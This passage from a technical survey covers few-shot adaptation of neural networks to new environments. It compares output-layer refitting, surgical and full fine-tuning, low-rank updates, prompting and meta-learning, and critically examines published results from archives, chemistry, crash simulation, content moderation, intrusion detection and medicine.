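The more common penalty, on squared weights, is biased towards features that vary more, according to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026). A feature that varies five times as much needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect, so its penalty is 25 times smaller. In the paper's simulation, a high-variance shortcut agreed with the answer in 90% of 1,000 samples. The output layer used the shortcut for most samples and fitted the exceptions with noise features.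 Whitening, which rescales the features to equal variance and removes their correlations, made accuracy nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than samples, and still helped considerably when there were more. Twenty target samples are too few to estimate the correlations among thousands of features, so the correlations would have to be estimated from unlabelled target data or from source data.

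Refitting the output layer is not always enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical data that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*). In the experiments of the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), training only the output layer gave the lowest AUC of all the strategies tested, 59.5%.

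### Tuning one block of layers

If the environments differ in how the inputs look, adjusting the beginning of the network can work better than adjusting the end. Suppose the first layer computes $Bx$ from an input $x$, and the target's sensor delivers $Mx$ instead, where $M$ is a reversible distortion such as dimming. Replacing $B$ with $BM^{-1}$ restores every later value exactly. Refitting the output layer may not work, because earlier layers can lose information from the distorted input.

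Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested this idea by tuning one part of a network at a time and freezing the rest. These are some of their results for target accuracy:

| Difference in the target | No adaptation | All weights tuned | Best single part | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
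| New subtypes of each category | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle block |
| Birds on mismatched backgrounds as common as on matching ones | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Output layer |
| Every class given another class's label | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Output layer |

The last row is an extreme concept shift, but it is easy to repair because the features still separate the classes and only the class names have changed.

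Real environments gave similar results. On the tumour images from different hospitals, a pretrained network scored 86.2% at the new hospital without adaptation. Tuning only its input layer raised this to 95.6%, while tuning the whole network gave 92.3% and tuning only the output layer gave 90.1%. The input layer's advantage makes sense if the hospitals differ mainly in staining and lighting. For satellite images from new regions, where buildings have different shapes and spacing, tuning the last three blocks worked best.

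These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers used held-out target data to choose which part to tune and when to stop training. An engineer with 20 labels could easily pick the wrong part. In one experiment, the researchers damaged the first block of a network with random noise. Tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while tuning only the output layer gave 33.7%. Tuning the whole network gave 87.8%, so it is the safer choice when the cause of the failure is unknown.

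Another method uses an automatic rule that makes bigger changes to layers whose gradient is large relative to their weights. (The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error fastest.) This rule matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but mostly did worse than fine-tuning only the best single part of the network.

### Low-rank updates

A low-rank update allows small changes throughout the network instead of large ones in one place. Like the site-specific corrections in Zou and colleagues' radio network, it keeps a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction $BA$, where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ has a million entries, but if $B$ has four columns and $A$ four rows, together they have only 8,000. One of the two matrices usually starts at zero, so training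 begins from the original network.

Such a correction can repair a difference at any depth in the network if each layer needs to change in only a few directions. But 20 samples are still far too few to determine 8,000 numbers per layer, so the update can memorise the samples if training runs too long.

### Fine-tuning every weight

Full fine-tuning can in principle repair any difference, including features the network never learned from the source, but it can also damage good features. Suppose the correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and a pretrained network already computes the ideal feature $x_1 + x_2$. It lacks only the correct output weight, $v = 2$. But in all the labelled samples, $x_2$ happens to be 0.

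If the engineer trains only the output weight $v$, it reaches 2 and the network is right everywhere. If the engineer trains all the weights at once, starting from $v = 0$, the weights in the feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ can change too. Because $x_2$ is 0 in every sample, $b_2$ stays at 1, while $v$ and $b_1$ grow until their product is 2. With very small training steps, they stop at $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$. The network then computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is right on every sample but wrong whenever $x_2$ is not 0.

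Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved that this feature distortion occurs in two-layer linear networks. They proposed fitting the output layer first and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the first step sets $v$ to 2, which leaves no error to push the feature's weights around. They then tested three approaches on pretrained image networks. They trained each network in one environment and tested it both there and in environments it had not seen, ten in all:

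| What they trained | Accuracy in the training environment | Accuracy in unseen environments |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Even when the researchers used the unseen environments to choose when to stop training early, full fine-tuning scored only 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the output layer alone. The harm from full fine-tuning depended on good pretrained features and a large difference between environments. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 71% in one unseen environment, against 66% for training the output layer alone.

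These training sets had at least about 20,000 examples, so this was not a test of few-shot adaptation. The mechanism should still matter with few samples, because they leave many directions of the target's inputs uncovered. But Kumar and colleagues usually started with a random output layer, whereas a network trained on the source already has a reasonable one if the target calls for the same kinds of answer. That may be why fitting the output layer first made less difference in the experiments of Lee, Seo and colleagues, where it improved on full fine-tuning by 0.5 to 1.6 points across four datasets with three labels per class.

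They also found that the risk of full fine-tuning depends on the network's earlier training. With three labels per class on the pictures of everyday objects, a network already trained on the same classes in another style scored 70.4% after full fine-tuning and 66.1% after refitting only the output layer. A network with only general pretraining scored 53.4% after full fine-tuning and 60.7% after refitting the output layer. This second network has to learn the classes from the few labels, so it is more likely to overfit.

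Recent work casts some doubt on whether fitting the output layer first helps by protecting the pretrained features. In a simulation with a small two-layer network, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that this method distorted the features about as much as ordinary full fine-tuning, although it gave better test results. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights kept distortion low, and so did training the two layers at very different speeds. These findings don't overturn the accuracies measured in 2022.

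### Examples in the prompt

A language model can also adapt without any change to its weights. The engineer puts several target inputs with their correct answers into the prompt, followed by the new input. The model's computation depends on everything in the prompt, so the examples can change how it treats the new input. This method is especially suited to concept shift, such as when a new client has a different standard for what counts as an offensive comment, because the examples supply the missing information about the environment. It works less well if the task requires knowledge or features the model lacks.

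Removing the examples restores the model's original behaviour exactly, so it keeps everything it learned in training. However, the model may show a form of overfitting by copying an accidental pattern in the examples, such as the most common answer. Its accuracy can also depend on which examples the engineer includes and in what order.

### Training a network to adapt

Meta-learning makes adaptation itself the goal of training. The engineer divides the source data into many small tasks and splits each one into a few examples for adaptation and others for testing. One well-known method, MAML, looks for starting weights $\theta$ that do well after one or a few training steps:

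$$\min_\theta \sum_e L_e^{\text{test}}\!\left(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_e^{\text{adapt}}(\theta)\right)$$

For each task $e$, the expression in brackets gives the weights after one step of size $\eta$ on the adaptation examples, and $L_e^{\text{test}}$ is the loss of those weights on the test examples. Another method, ProtoNet, averages the features of each class's labelled examples in the target and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. It takes no training steps in the target.

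Meta-learning methods did well on early benchmarks, whose new tasks used the same kind of images as the training tasks. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2020) took networks trained on ordinary photographs and tested them on new classes from four other kinds of images: diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Meta-learning averaged 12.8% lower accuracy than simple fine-tuning, and newer meta-learning methods did worse than older ones. In some cases, meta-learning did worse than a network with random weights.

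Meta-learning assumes that future tasks resemble the training tasks. This test severely violated that assumption, because the networks trained on photographs of everyday things and then had to adapt to X-rays. The method makes more sense when engineers can train on many environments similar to the new ones. Dhara and Romero's radio network, for instance, learned how to use a new site's measurements by training on dozens of simulated sites, and the new sites came from the same simulator.

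### A few labels or many unlabelled samples

Lee, Seo and colleagues compared collecting thousands of unlabelled target images, which are often free, with paying for a few labels. In their comparison, the engineer has a source-trained network but no longer has the source data. Six existing methods used 80% of the target images without labels. Several of them treat the network's own predictions as provisional labels, or train the network to make similar predictions for similar images.

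| Target images | No adaptation | Best unlabelled method | Fine-tuning, 3 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office objects | 77.6% | 90.2% | 87.6% |
| Everyday objects in other styles | 59.3% | 72.1% | 70.4% |
| Objects from other photo collections | 56.7% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| Wild animals at other camera sites | 29.2% | 31.0% | 48.4% |
| Real photographs, after synthetic training | 47.8% | 86.8% | 83.3% (20 labels per class) |

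The best unlabelled method did better than fine-tuning on three of the five datasets, so the paper's title is too strong. But an engineer without labels doesn't know which method is best. On the wild animal dataset, five of the six unlabelled methods made the network worse than no adaptation, while fine-tuning with one label per class raised accuracy to 39.2%. The mix of species differs greatly between camera sites, and methods that learn from the network's own guesses can reinforce its mistakes when the proportions of the classes change.

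The methods that used unlabelled images also depended heavily on their settings. One method's accuracy on the office objects was more than 50 points lower with the worst of five learning rates than with the best. A published score for choosing settings without labels did not track accuracy. The researchers also tested three of the methods with three different sets of known classes. All three methods lost accuracy when the unlabelled images included objects from unknown classes, but they still did better than the unadapted network in eight of the nine comparisons.

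The label counts slightly understate the labeling effort in this comparison. The researchers used one extra label per class to choose the learning rate, and in the one-label case they reused the rate chosen with three labels per class. Finding exactly three images of every class may also require looking through many more, especially when some species are rare.

*Few-shot Metric Domain Adaptation* (Kudo, Kagiwada and Iyatomi, 2024) reports the same weakness in diagnosing plant diseases from photographs taken in new fields. Training a network to make source and target features indistinguishable, using all the target images without labels, lowered the diagnostic score for tomatoes (F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms) from 48.0 to 44.5. Matching the overall distributions doesn't ensure that each disease in the target lines up with the same disease in the source. Fine-tuning with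 ten labels per disease raised the score to 73.7.

### Which samples to label

A random target sample has the right proportions, but it may contain none of the important cases. If 1% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of including none of them. Taking equal numbers of ill and healthy patients solves this, but an output layer refitted on them treats illness and health as equally likely. That overstates the odds of illness by a factor of 99, so the engineer has to divide the predicted odds by 99.

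If the engineer suspects a shortcut, the most useful samples are those on which the shortcut and the better feature conflict, because samples on which they agree give no reason to prefer either. If the shortcut is unknown, a reasonable way to find such samples is to train several networks on the source and label target inputs on which they disagree. Hill and colleagues discuss another method, which gives extra weight to labelled examples for which the original network assigned a low probability to the correct answer. This tends to balance the groups without anyone having to identify them, but it would also give extra weight to mislabelled examples. Samples selected in these ways can't be used to estimate the error rate, which requires a separate random sample.

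### When to stop, and how to keep old skills

Without a good stopping rule, fine-tuning can continue past the point where the network performs best. In the plant study, a network fine-tuned on cucumbers with ten labels per disease scored 76.3 after 120 rounds but 70.1 after 1,000. The researchers could identify the better stopping point only by looking at the test data. With three labels per disease, the network scored 69.7 after 1,000 rounds, so training for too long lost almost all the benefit of the extra labels.

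One option is to fix the number of steps in advance and use a few labels to choose the learning rate. Lee, Seo and colleagues used 1,000 steps and picked the one of four rates with the lowest loss on one held-out labeled sample per class. The loss is more informative than accuracy because accuracy on 20 samples can have a standard error of 11 percentage points. An engineer with several source environments can also leave one out of training, adapt the network to it with 20 labels, and see how many steps work best on the rest of that environment's data.

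Source data can help stabilise the adaptation. Kudo and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the features of each target image close to those of source images with the same disease and away from those with other diseases. After 1,000 rounds with ten labels per disease, the term improved the score by 7.2 points for cucumbers, 5.4 for eggplants and 0.7 for tomatoes. They also report that it reduced the harm from training too long, but for tomatoes the score fell 6.0 points from its best with the term and only 1.1 without it.

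Including examples from the source environment also helps preserve accuracy there. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the output layer of a photograph classifier on images with altered textures to make it rely more on shape. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. When they included ordinary photographs in the refitting data, accuracy fell only to 74.5%, and the classifier kept most of its increased reliance on shape.

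Under concept shift, mixing source examples with the 20 labeled target examples can do harm, because the many source examples would outweigh the target ones. If the network has to work in both environments, the engineer can keep a separate output layer or low-rank correction for each. If it will be used only in the target environment, keeping a copy of the original network is enough to preserve performance in the source environment.

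## How much error a few samples recover in practice

In published studies, a few target labels recover anywhere from none to most of the avoidable gap. Calculating the recovered fraction requires a target-trained reference, which few of these studies include, but their figures still give a minimum. The reference's error cannot be below zero, so the avoidable gap is at most the source-trained model's error in the target. The share of that error that adaptation removes is therefore a lower limit on the recovered fraction, as long as the reference does better than the source-trained model.

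### Ten pages from an archive

Archives often convert handwritten pages to text by first using one network to find the lines on the page, then another to read them. In *Generalization of Text Line Segmentation for HTR in Historical Documents*, Pathirage, Corbillé and colleagues (2026) tested how well line finders work on collections that weren't in their training data. They trained the finders on 336 pages from one Norwegian and two German collections, then applied them to six others in Norwegian, Swedish and English.

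To isolate the effect of line finding, they trained a separate reading network for each collection on hand-marked lines. When given hand-marked lines, these networks had character error rates of 1.6% to 4.6%. The table shows how many percentage points the error rose, averaged over the six collections, when a finder marked the lines instead. Hi-SAM is a large network designed for text, and YOLO is a smaller, general-purpose object detector.

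| Line finder | No target pages | 10 pages | 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-SAM | 2.90 | 1.69 | 1.19 |
| YOLO | 4.36 | 2.04 | 1.42 |

Measured against hand-marked lines, Hi-SAM recovered 42% of the gap with 10 pages and 59% with 50, while YOLO recovered 53% and 67%. Hand-marked lines are a stricter reference than a finder trained on the target collection, since even finders trained on hundreds of pages from a single collection left a gap of 0.3 to 1.9 points on that collection. If a target-trained finder left 0.5 points on the six new collections, Hi-SAM would have recovered 50% of the avoidable gap with 10 pages and 71% with 50.

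The first ten pages reduced Hi-SAM's gap by 0.12 points per page, and the next forty by 0.0125 points per page. In the theory of shared features, the error has a fixed part and a part proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of new samples. If the gap follows the curve $a + b/n$, the measurements at 10 and 50 pages give $a = 1.07$ and $b = 6.25$, so even 500 pages would leave a gap of 1.08 points. Two measurements can't establish the shape of the curve, however, and with $1/\sqrt{n}$ in place of $1/n$, the gap would eventually fall to 0.79 points.

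The benefit also depends on how one measures error. On a set of Swedish mining records, training Hi-SAM on ten pages raised its score for overlap with the hand-drawn boxes from 40.6 to 73.9, but the character error fell only from 4.20% to 3.89%. A box that is slightly too large scores poorly for overlap but still contains the whole line. The pages probably taught it how tightly people had drawn the boxes in that collection, which is easy to learn but has little effect on how well the text is recognized.

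Besides the ten training pages, Pathirage and colleagues used each collection's full validation set of 18 to 50 labelled pages to choose the best version of each network. An archive would therefore need 28 to 60 labelled pages to repeat the procedure.

### Why a systematic error is cheap to fix

A few samples help most when a single cause produces much of the error. One example is interatomic potentials in chemistry, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Each labelled sample requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation of the correct values. Universal potentials are networks trained on materials from across the periodic table, mostly in arrangements close to their lowest energy, where the forces are small.

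Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, found that three of these potentials predict forces that are too weak in high-energy arrangements. For each of 1,000 compounds absent from the training data, they fitted a straight line to the predicted forces plotted against the correct ones. A slope of 1 means no systematic error, but for each potential the slope was below 1 in more than 90% of compounds.

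If $F$ is the correct force on an atom, the prediction is roughly

$$f = sF + e$$

where $s$ is the slope for that compound and $e$ is an error that varies from atom to atom. With $s = 0.86$ and no other error, correct forces of 1 and 2 become predictions of 0.86 and 1.72. Multiplying every prediction by $1/0.86 = 1.16$ corrects both, as well as the forces in arrangements that nobody has recalculated. Only one number is unknown, and every labelled force carries information about it. A single arrangement provides three force components per atom, so one new calculation supplies many measurements of the same number. The errors $e$ are much more expensive to fix because knowing them in one arrangement may reveal little about another.

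Deng and colleagues tested the repair on a potential called CHGNet, using a compound of lithium, boron, phosphorus and oxygen. Before the repair, the slope was 0.859 and the average force error was 0.190 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å). They added one adjustable multiplier, froze all the other weights, and fitted the multiplier to a single recalculated arrangement of atoms. The slope rose to 0.965 and the error fell to 0.166 eV/Å. Restoring the slope to exactly 1 would have given an error of 0.162 eV/Å.

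One calculation therefore achieved about 86% of the improvement available from correcting the slope, but removed only 13% of the total error. Across the 1,000 compounds, correcting the slope would remove about 15%. Deng and colleagues are right that a single sample can largely repair the systematic weakness, but most of the error in the forces has other sources. When they tuned all the weights on ten arrangements, the error fell by 34%, to 0.125 eV/Å. The ten include one they kept for choosing when to stop training, so they used no other labels.

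The tutorial *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that fine-tuning also needs little data for solid electrolytes, defects in metals and several other materials. But more samples do not help if they all come from the same narrow range. In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, Wong and Yang (2026) adapted a universal potential trained on crystals to a liquid solution of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved metal ions. They compared two ways of collecting up to 50 atomic arrangements.

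In one method, the unadapted potential simulated the liquid, and Wong and Yang took all the samples from those simulations. In the other, they collected about ten samples, fine-tuned the potential, continued the simulation with the improved version, and repeated this for five rounds. These are the errors in energy on 22 separate test arrangements, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom:

| Where the samples came from | 0 samples | 10 | 21 | 50 |
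|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations by the unadapted potential | 21.24 | 10.30 | 11.34 | 10.19 |
| Simulations by successively adapted versions | 21.24 | 10.06 | 5.99 | 5.79 |

Ten samples halved the error with either method. Another 40 from the unadapted potential barely reduced it further, because that potential's simulations rarely reached the arrangements it described badly. Eleven more from the adapted potential cut the remaining error by 40%. With 50 samples, the recovered fraction is at least 52% when sampling from the unadapted potential and at least 73% when sampling from the adapted one. Both methods reduced force errors by only about 15%.

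### Warm starts and fresh starts

Fine-tuning a source-trained network is called a warm start. Its benefit depends on how well a network could do by learning from the target samples without the source training. Car makers face this choice when they simulate a side impact on the B-pillar, the post between a car's front and rear doors. The simulations are slow, so engineers train networks to predict how far each point on the pillar will move. In *Mask-Morph Graph U-Net*, Li, Lehrer and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on related pillars and fine-tuned it on a new one, changing only about 0.5% of its weights. They compared it with a network trained from scratch on the new pillar. The table gives the average errors in millimetres:

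| New pillar | Warm start, 50 samples | From scratch, 50 | Warm start, 300 | From scratch, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pillar, wider range of shapes | 0.214 | 0.587 | 0.160 | 0.318 |
| Different pillar of similar size | 0.282 | 0.641 | 0.206 | 0.312 |
| Larger and more complex pillar | 1.046 | 1.509 | 0.682 | 0.819 |
| Full-size, highly complex pillar | 1.707 | 2.176 | 1.264 | 1.377 |

In the first two rows, 50 samples after pretraining beat 300 without it, which is the result Li and colleagues emphasise. This did not hold in the last two rows, where the new pillar differed more from the earlier ones. Pretraining also helped less as target data increased. With 50 samples, it reduced the error by 64% in the first row and 22% in the last, compared with 50% and 8% with 300 samples.

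The two networks also received different amounts of training. The warm-started one had 1,000 rounds on the earlier pillars and 1,000 on the new one, while the other had 1,000 in total. Li and colleagues separately trained the same kind of network for 2,000 rounds on 300 samples of the pillar in the first row, using both of their training stages but no other pillars. Its error was 0.126 mm, lower than the 0.160 mm after pretraining on related shapes. The advantage at 300 samples in that row may therefore have come from the longer and more elaborate training. They report no such comparison for 50 samples, where experience with related pillars would probably matter more.

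In the archive study, Pathirage and colleagues also trained a fresh start, a version of YOLO that had learned from ordinary photographs but not from other manuscripts. With 10 pages, its average gap was 20.23 points, against 2.04 for the warm start, which had learned from other manuscripts. Most of the fresh start's gap came from one Norwegian collection, where it got 94.56% of characters wrong. With 50 pages, both versions had an average gap of 1.42 points, and the fresh start did better on one volume of Swedish police records. The earlier manuscript training therefore saved at most 40 labelled pages per collection, although it made a large difference to an archive with only ten.

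How many samples a fresh start needs to catch up also depends on what the network has already learned. YOLO could already detect objects in photographs, whereas the crash networks trained from scratch had no earlier training. Zhao and colleagues' small language models, which needed very few examples, had already learned both of the operations they had to combine.

### Offensive language and differing annotation standards

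Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, studied two datasets with considerably different rules for what counts as offensive. They trained a multilingual network on English comments labelled mainly for insults and profanity. The target dataset contained English, French and Arabic messages that its creators found by searching for words about identity. Its labels also covered indirect discrimination that contained no swearing.

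The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for offensive messages and one for inoffensive ones. The network scored 0.795 on new comments from the source dataset. The table shows its scores in the target before and after fine-tuning on 500 examples in the relevant language. The next column shows the scores of a network fine-tuned on all the available target examples, about 1,700 to 2,800 per language, mixed with some source data. The last column shows the score for calling every message offensive, calculated from the share of offensive messages.

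| Language | No target examples | 500 examples | All target examples | Always "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.538 | 0.469 |
| French | 0.366 | 0.608 | 0.637 | 0.443 |
| Arabic | 0.254 | 0.684 | 0.679 | 0.421 |

Measured against the network trained on all the target examples, 500 examples recovered 74% of the avoidable gap in English, 89% in French and 101% in Arabic. However, the starting scores were worse than always giving the same answer would have scored. About a third of the source comments were offensive, compared with 88% of the English target messages, 80% of the French and 73% of the Arabic. Learning to answer "offensive" every time would account for about half of the English improvement and 30% to 40% of the improvements in French and Arabic.

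Ren and colleagues attribute most of the original drop to the dataset rather than the language. In English, where only the dataset changed, the score fell by 0.364. Switching to French lowered it by a further 0.065 and to Arabic by 0.177. They conclude that differing annotation standards were the main cause. But training on nearly 2,800 English examples recovered only 0.107 of the 0.364, and it should have recovered most of it if the drop came mainly from a different standard that the network could learn. The rest may reflect inconsistent labels, or the difficulty of recognising inoffensive messages when they make up only 12% of the data. Labelling the same messages under both sets of rules would measure the effect of the standards directly.

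Part of the original skill carried over, as shown by a comparison with a network that had no source training. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned both the source-trained network and a general multilingual network on 50, 200 and 500 examples, with three random samples of each size. The source-trained network generally did better when examples were few, even though the labelling rules had changed. But in English, the general network repeatedly learned to give every message the same label when it had 50 or 200 examples, and the source-trained network sometimes did too. Training reliably avoided this in all three languages only with 500 examples.

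### When more samples bring no steady improvement

Recovery isn't always fastest at first. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models to detect attacks in one industrial network's traffic. All four had F1 scores of about 0.97 on that network and between 0.17 and 0.28 on a second one. The models had learned shortcuts. For example, the decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, relied heavily on whether a message lacked a destination port. The port was missing from 40.5% of attack traffic in the first network and 0.42% in the second.

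Hakim and colleagues then adapted the models using about 590 to 14,805 labelled samples from the target. The decision tree improved only with all 14,805 samples, which raised its F1 score from 0.170 to 0.638. A small recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, reached 0.585 with 2,961 samples but fell to 0.429 with 14,805. A simple feed-forward network's score rose only from 0.264 to 0.289, and a small convolutional network never improved.

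With $1-F_1$ as the error, the tree recovered at least 56% of the avoidable gap and the feed-forward network at least 3%. The true fractions could be much higher, because the models received only 16 coarse features and even a model trained on target data might not have scored much better. The starting scores were very poor. The reported results imply that about a tenth of the test traffic was attacks, so labeling everything an attack would have given an $F_1$ of about 0.19, slightly higher than the tree's score before adaptation.

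Hakim and colleagues rebuilt the tree from all the source data plus the target sample but fine-tuned the networks on the target sample alone, so the differences between the models do not show that some designs can adapt and others can't. The source data contained about 210,000 training examples, so the target sample made up less than 3% of the tree's data at every sample size except the largest, where it made up 6.6%. The tree may have improved late simply because the smaller samples had too few target examples to change its rules.

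The networks may have had too little training. They trained on each sample for only five passes, at a tenth of the original learning rate. If the batch size was unchanged, even the largest sample gave only about 290 training steps. A typical step would change a weight by at most 0.0001, so most weights could move by only about 0.03. The recurrent network improved under the same procedure, so small steps do not prevent all adaptation, but a higher learning rate might have helped the convolutional network. Another possible reason for the recurrent network's later decline, which Hakim and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that the weight given to attacks in training changed with the sample.

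### What happens in earlier environments

Fine-tuning can improve a network in the target environment while making it worse in the source. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 500 Arabic examples, its score on the original English comments fell from 0.795 to 0.655. French examples lowered it to 0.530, and English ones to 0.435. English examples lowered the score most even though the original task was also in English. This is probably because similar English messages had different labels in the two datasets, so learning the new rule meant overwriting the old one.

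The change in proportions contributed too. After fine-tuning on one of the three English samples, the network scored only 0.248 on the original comments. If a third of those comments were offensive, as in the source training data, a network that labeled every comment offensive would score 0.25.

Mixing in old examples limits this loss, as it did in the refitting experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned one network on all the target examples, plus 30% as many source examples. Its source score fell only to 0.754, and its target scores were about as good as, or better than, those after separate fine-tuning on 500 examples. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the source examples, because this network also had much more target data, but it shows that one network can gain most of the improvement available from the target data without losing much performance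 on the source.

Giving the network information about its environment may also reduce the conflict. In *Geometry-Aided Channel Deduction with Partial Channel Estimates and Uncalibrated Digital Twin*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate a full radio channel from measurements on a few antennas and frequencies. One network received only these measurements, another also received the phone's position, and a third received likely signal paths calculated from a map of the buildings. They trained all three on six simulated sites in San Francisco and Shanghai, then fine-tuned them at a site in Singapore.

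Before fine-tuning, the network with the map had an average error equal to 15% of the signal's energy in Singapore. The other two had errors of 106% and 107%, worse than predicting no signal. Even after hundreds of training steps, they did worse in Singapore than the network with the map did before fine-tuning. They also became much less accurate at an earlier site. The network with the map improved in Singapore and remained accurate at the earlier site.

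The map may have helped because it distinguishes the sites, so the network can learn the new site's answers without overwriting the old ones. But the network with the map also started closer to the right answers in Singapore, so it had less to change. Fine-tuning all three networks until they were equally accurate in Singapore, then comparing their losses elsewhere, would separate these two explanations. The sites were also simulated, and Ruan and colleagues tracked accuracy by training steps rather than by samples.

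### The draw of the sample and the choice of result

Two samples of the same size can produce very different networks. Ren and colleagues report a score of 0.435 on the original task after English fine-tuning, which is the average of three repeats that scored 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248. The drop from 0.795 was 0.11 in the best repeat and 0.55 in the worst, and the average has a standard error of about 0.13.

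Repeats can agree even when the result is unreliable. With 50 or 200 English examples, the fresh-start networks sometimes scored exactly the same in all three repeats because each network gave every message the same answer. The standard deviation was then zero, so an engineer who looked only at that number would have missed the failure.

Choosing the best result after the fact makes adaptation look better than it is. Hakim and colleagues trained the convolutional network five times from different random starting points, and its F1 score in the target varied with a standard deviation of 0.106 before any adaptation. With that much variation, the best of four runs would score about 0.11 above the average by luck alone. The recurrent network's peak of 0.585 with 2,961 samples may be inflated for the same reason, since it was the best of four sample sizes. An engineer could not have known to stop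 there without a separate labelled test set.

The amount of error recovered depends just as much on the target collection. In the archive study, ten pages reduced the character error with YOLO on the Norwegian collection from 10.81% to 3.08%, recovering 84% of the gap to hand-marked lines. On one volume of Swedish police records, ten pages reduced the error only from 7.53% to 7.12%, recovering 14% of the gap. Excluding the Norwegian collection lowers YOLO's overall recovered fraction with ten pages from 53% to 37%.

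Pathirage and colleagues show this variation by reporting results for all six collections, but they give only one result for each sample size. Their fifty-page sample also included the ten pages from the smaller sample, so an unusually informative ten would improve both results. The recovery curve would then look smooth even if a different ten pages would have produced a quite different curve.

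## Whether a system can be relied on in a new environment

A hospital considering a model needs to know how often the model will be wrong there, but usually the only figure available is its score on data from the developers' environment. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes worse performance at other sites as an expected result of distribution shift. However, the drop in performance varies so much that a good score in the developers' environment does little to predict how the model will perform at any particular new site.

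### What medical models lose at another hospital

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a test of a model that estimates risk in pregnancy from measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. The model combines several older learning methods instead of using a deep network. Researchers trained it on Asian datasets and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria, where its AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.865. With the threshold set to flag 20% of the women who are not at high risk, it identified 95.7% of high-risk women in the Asian data and 74.5% in the Nigerian data.

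The model's probabilities also became less reliable. The expected calibration error, which is the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, rose from 0.045 to 0.234. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581, with a 95% interval (0.430 to 0.732) that includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

Some of this loss was probably avoidable. Training on one source dataset gave an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while training on another gave 0.816. If these figures come from the same 382 records, a better choice of source data would have removed at least 0.055 of the 0.099 drop. The sample is small, though, and the interval for the AUROC of 0.865 runs from 0.822 to 0.905.

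Reviews of many models give a better idea of the typical loss. One covers 28 studies, with 60,796 patients, of models that predict hypothermia during surgery. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) reports that their average C-index, a ranking score similar to the AUC, was 0.84 on training data, 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 at other sites. Yesil attributes the drop to overfitting, but models that had merely memorised their training patients would also have done worse in internal validation, and on average these did not. The comparison is loose because different studies contribute to each average, and the intervals for the last two figures just overlap.

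The loss was smaller for models that tell two kinds of brain tumour apart on scans. Across 39 studies, average sensitivity, the share of cases a model detects, fell from 88.9% to 83.8%, according to Yesil's *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (2026).

Individual models can lose far more than these averages suggest. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* tested a network that detects eye disease in diabetics on a second public dataset. *NeuroPlast* did the same with networks that diagnose pneumonia and skin cancer.

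| Task | Measure | At home | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease that needs referral | Sensitivity | 92.7% | 35.0% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Accuracy | 97.9% | 79.5% |
| Melanoma | Sensitivity | 45.2% | 18.6% |

The first two networks failed in different ways. The pneumonia network still found 99.4% of cases but correctly cleared only 59.4% of healthy patients. Its AUC was 0.949, so it still ranked patients well, and a higher threshold might prevent many of the false alarms. Setting a threshold means estimating one number, which takes few local labels. The eye-disease network's AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.795, which means it ranked patients less well, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Recalibrating it with labels from the new dataset raised its agreement with human graders from 0.455 to 0.583, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This closed about 31% of the gap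 to 0.873, its score in its original environment.

Across four versions of the eye-disease network, each trained with a different random seed, scores for this agreement had a standard deviation of 0.009 on the home dataset and 0.057 on the new one. As with the image networks of D'Amour and colleagues, versions that scored nearly the same on home data differed considerably on new data.

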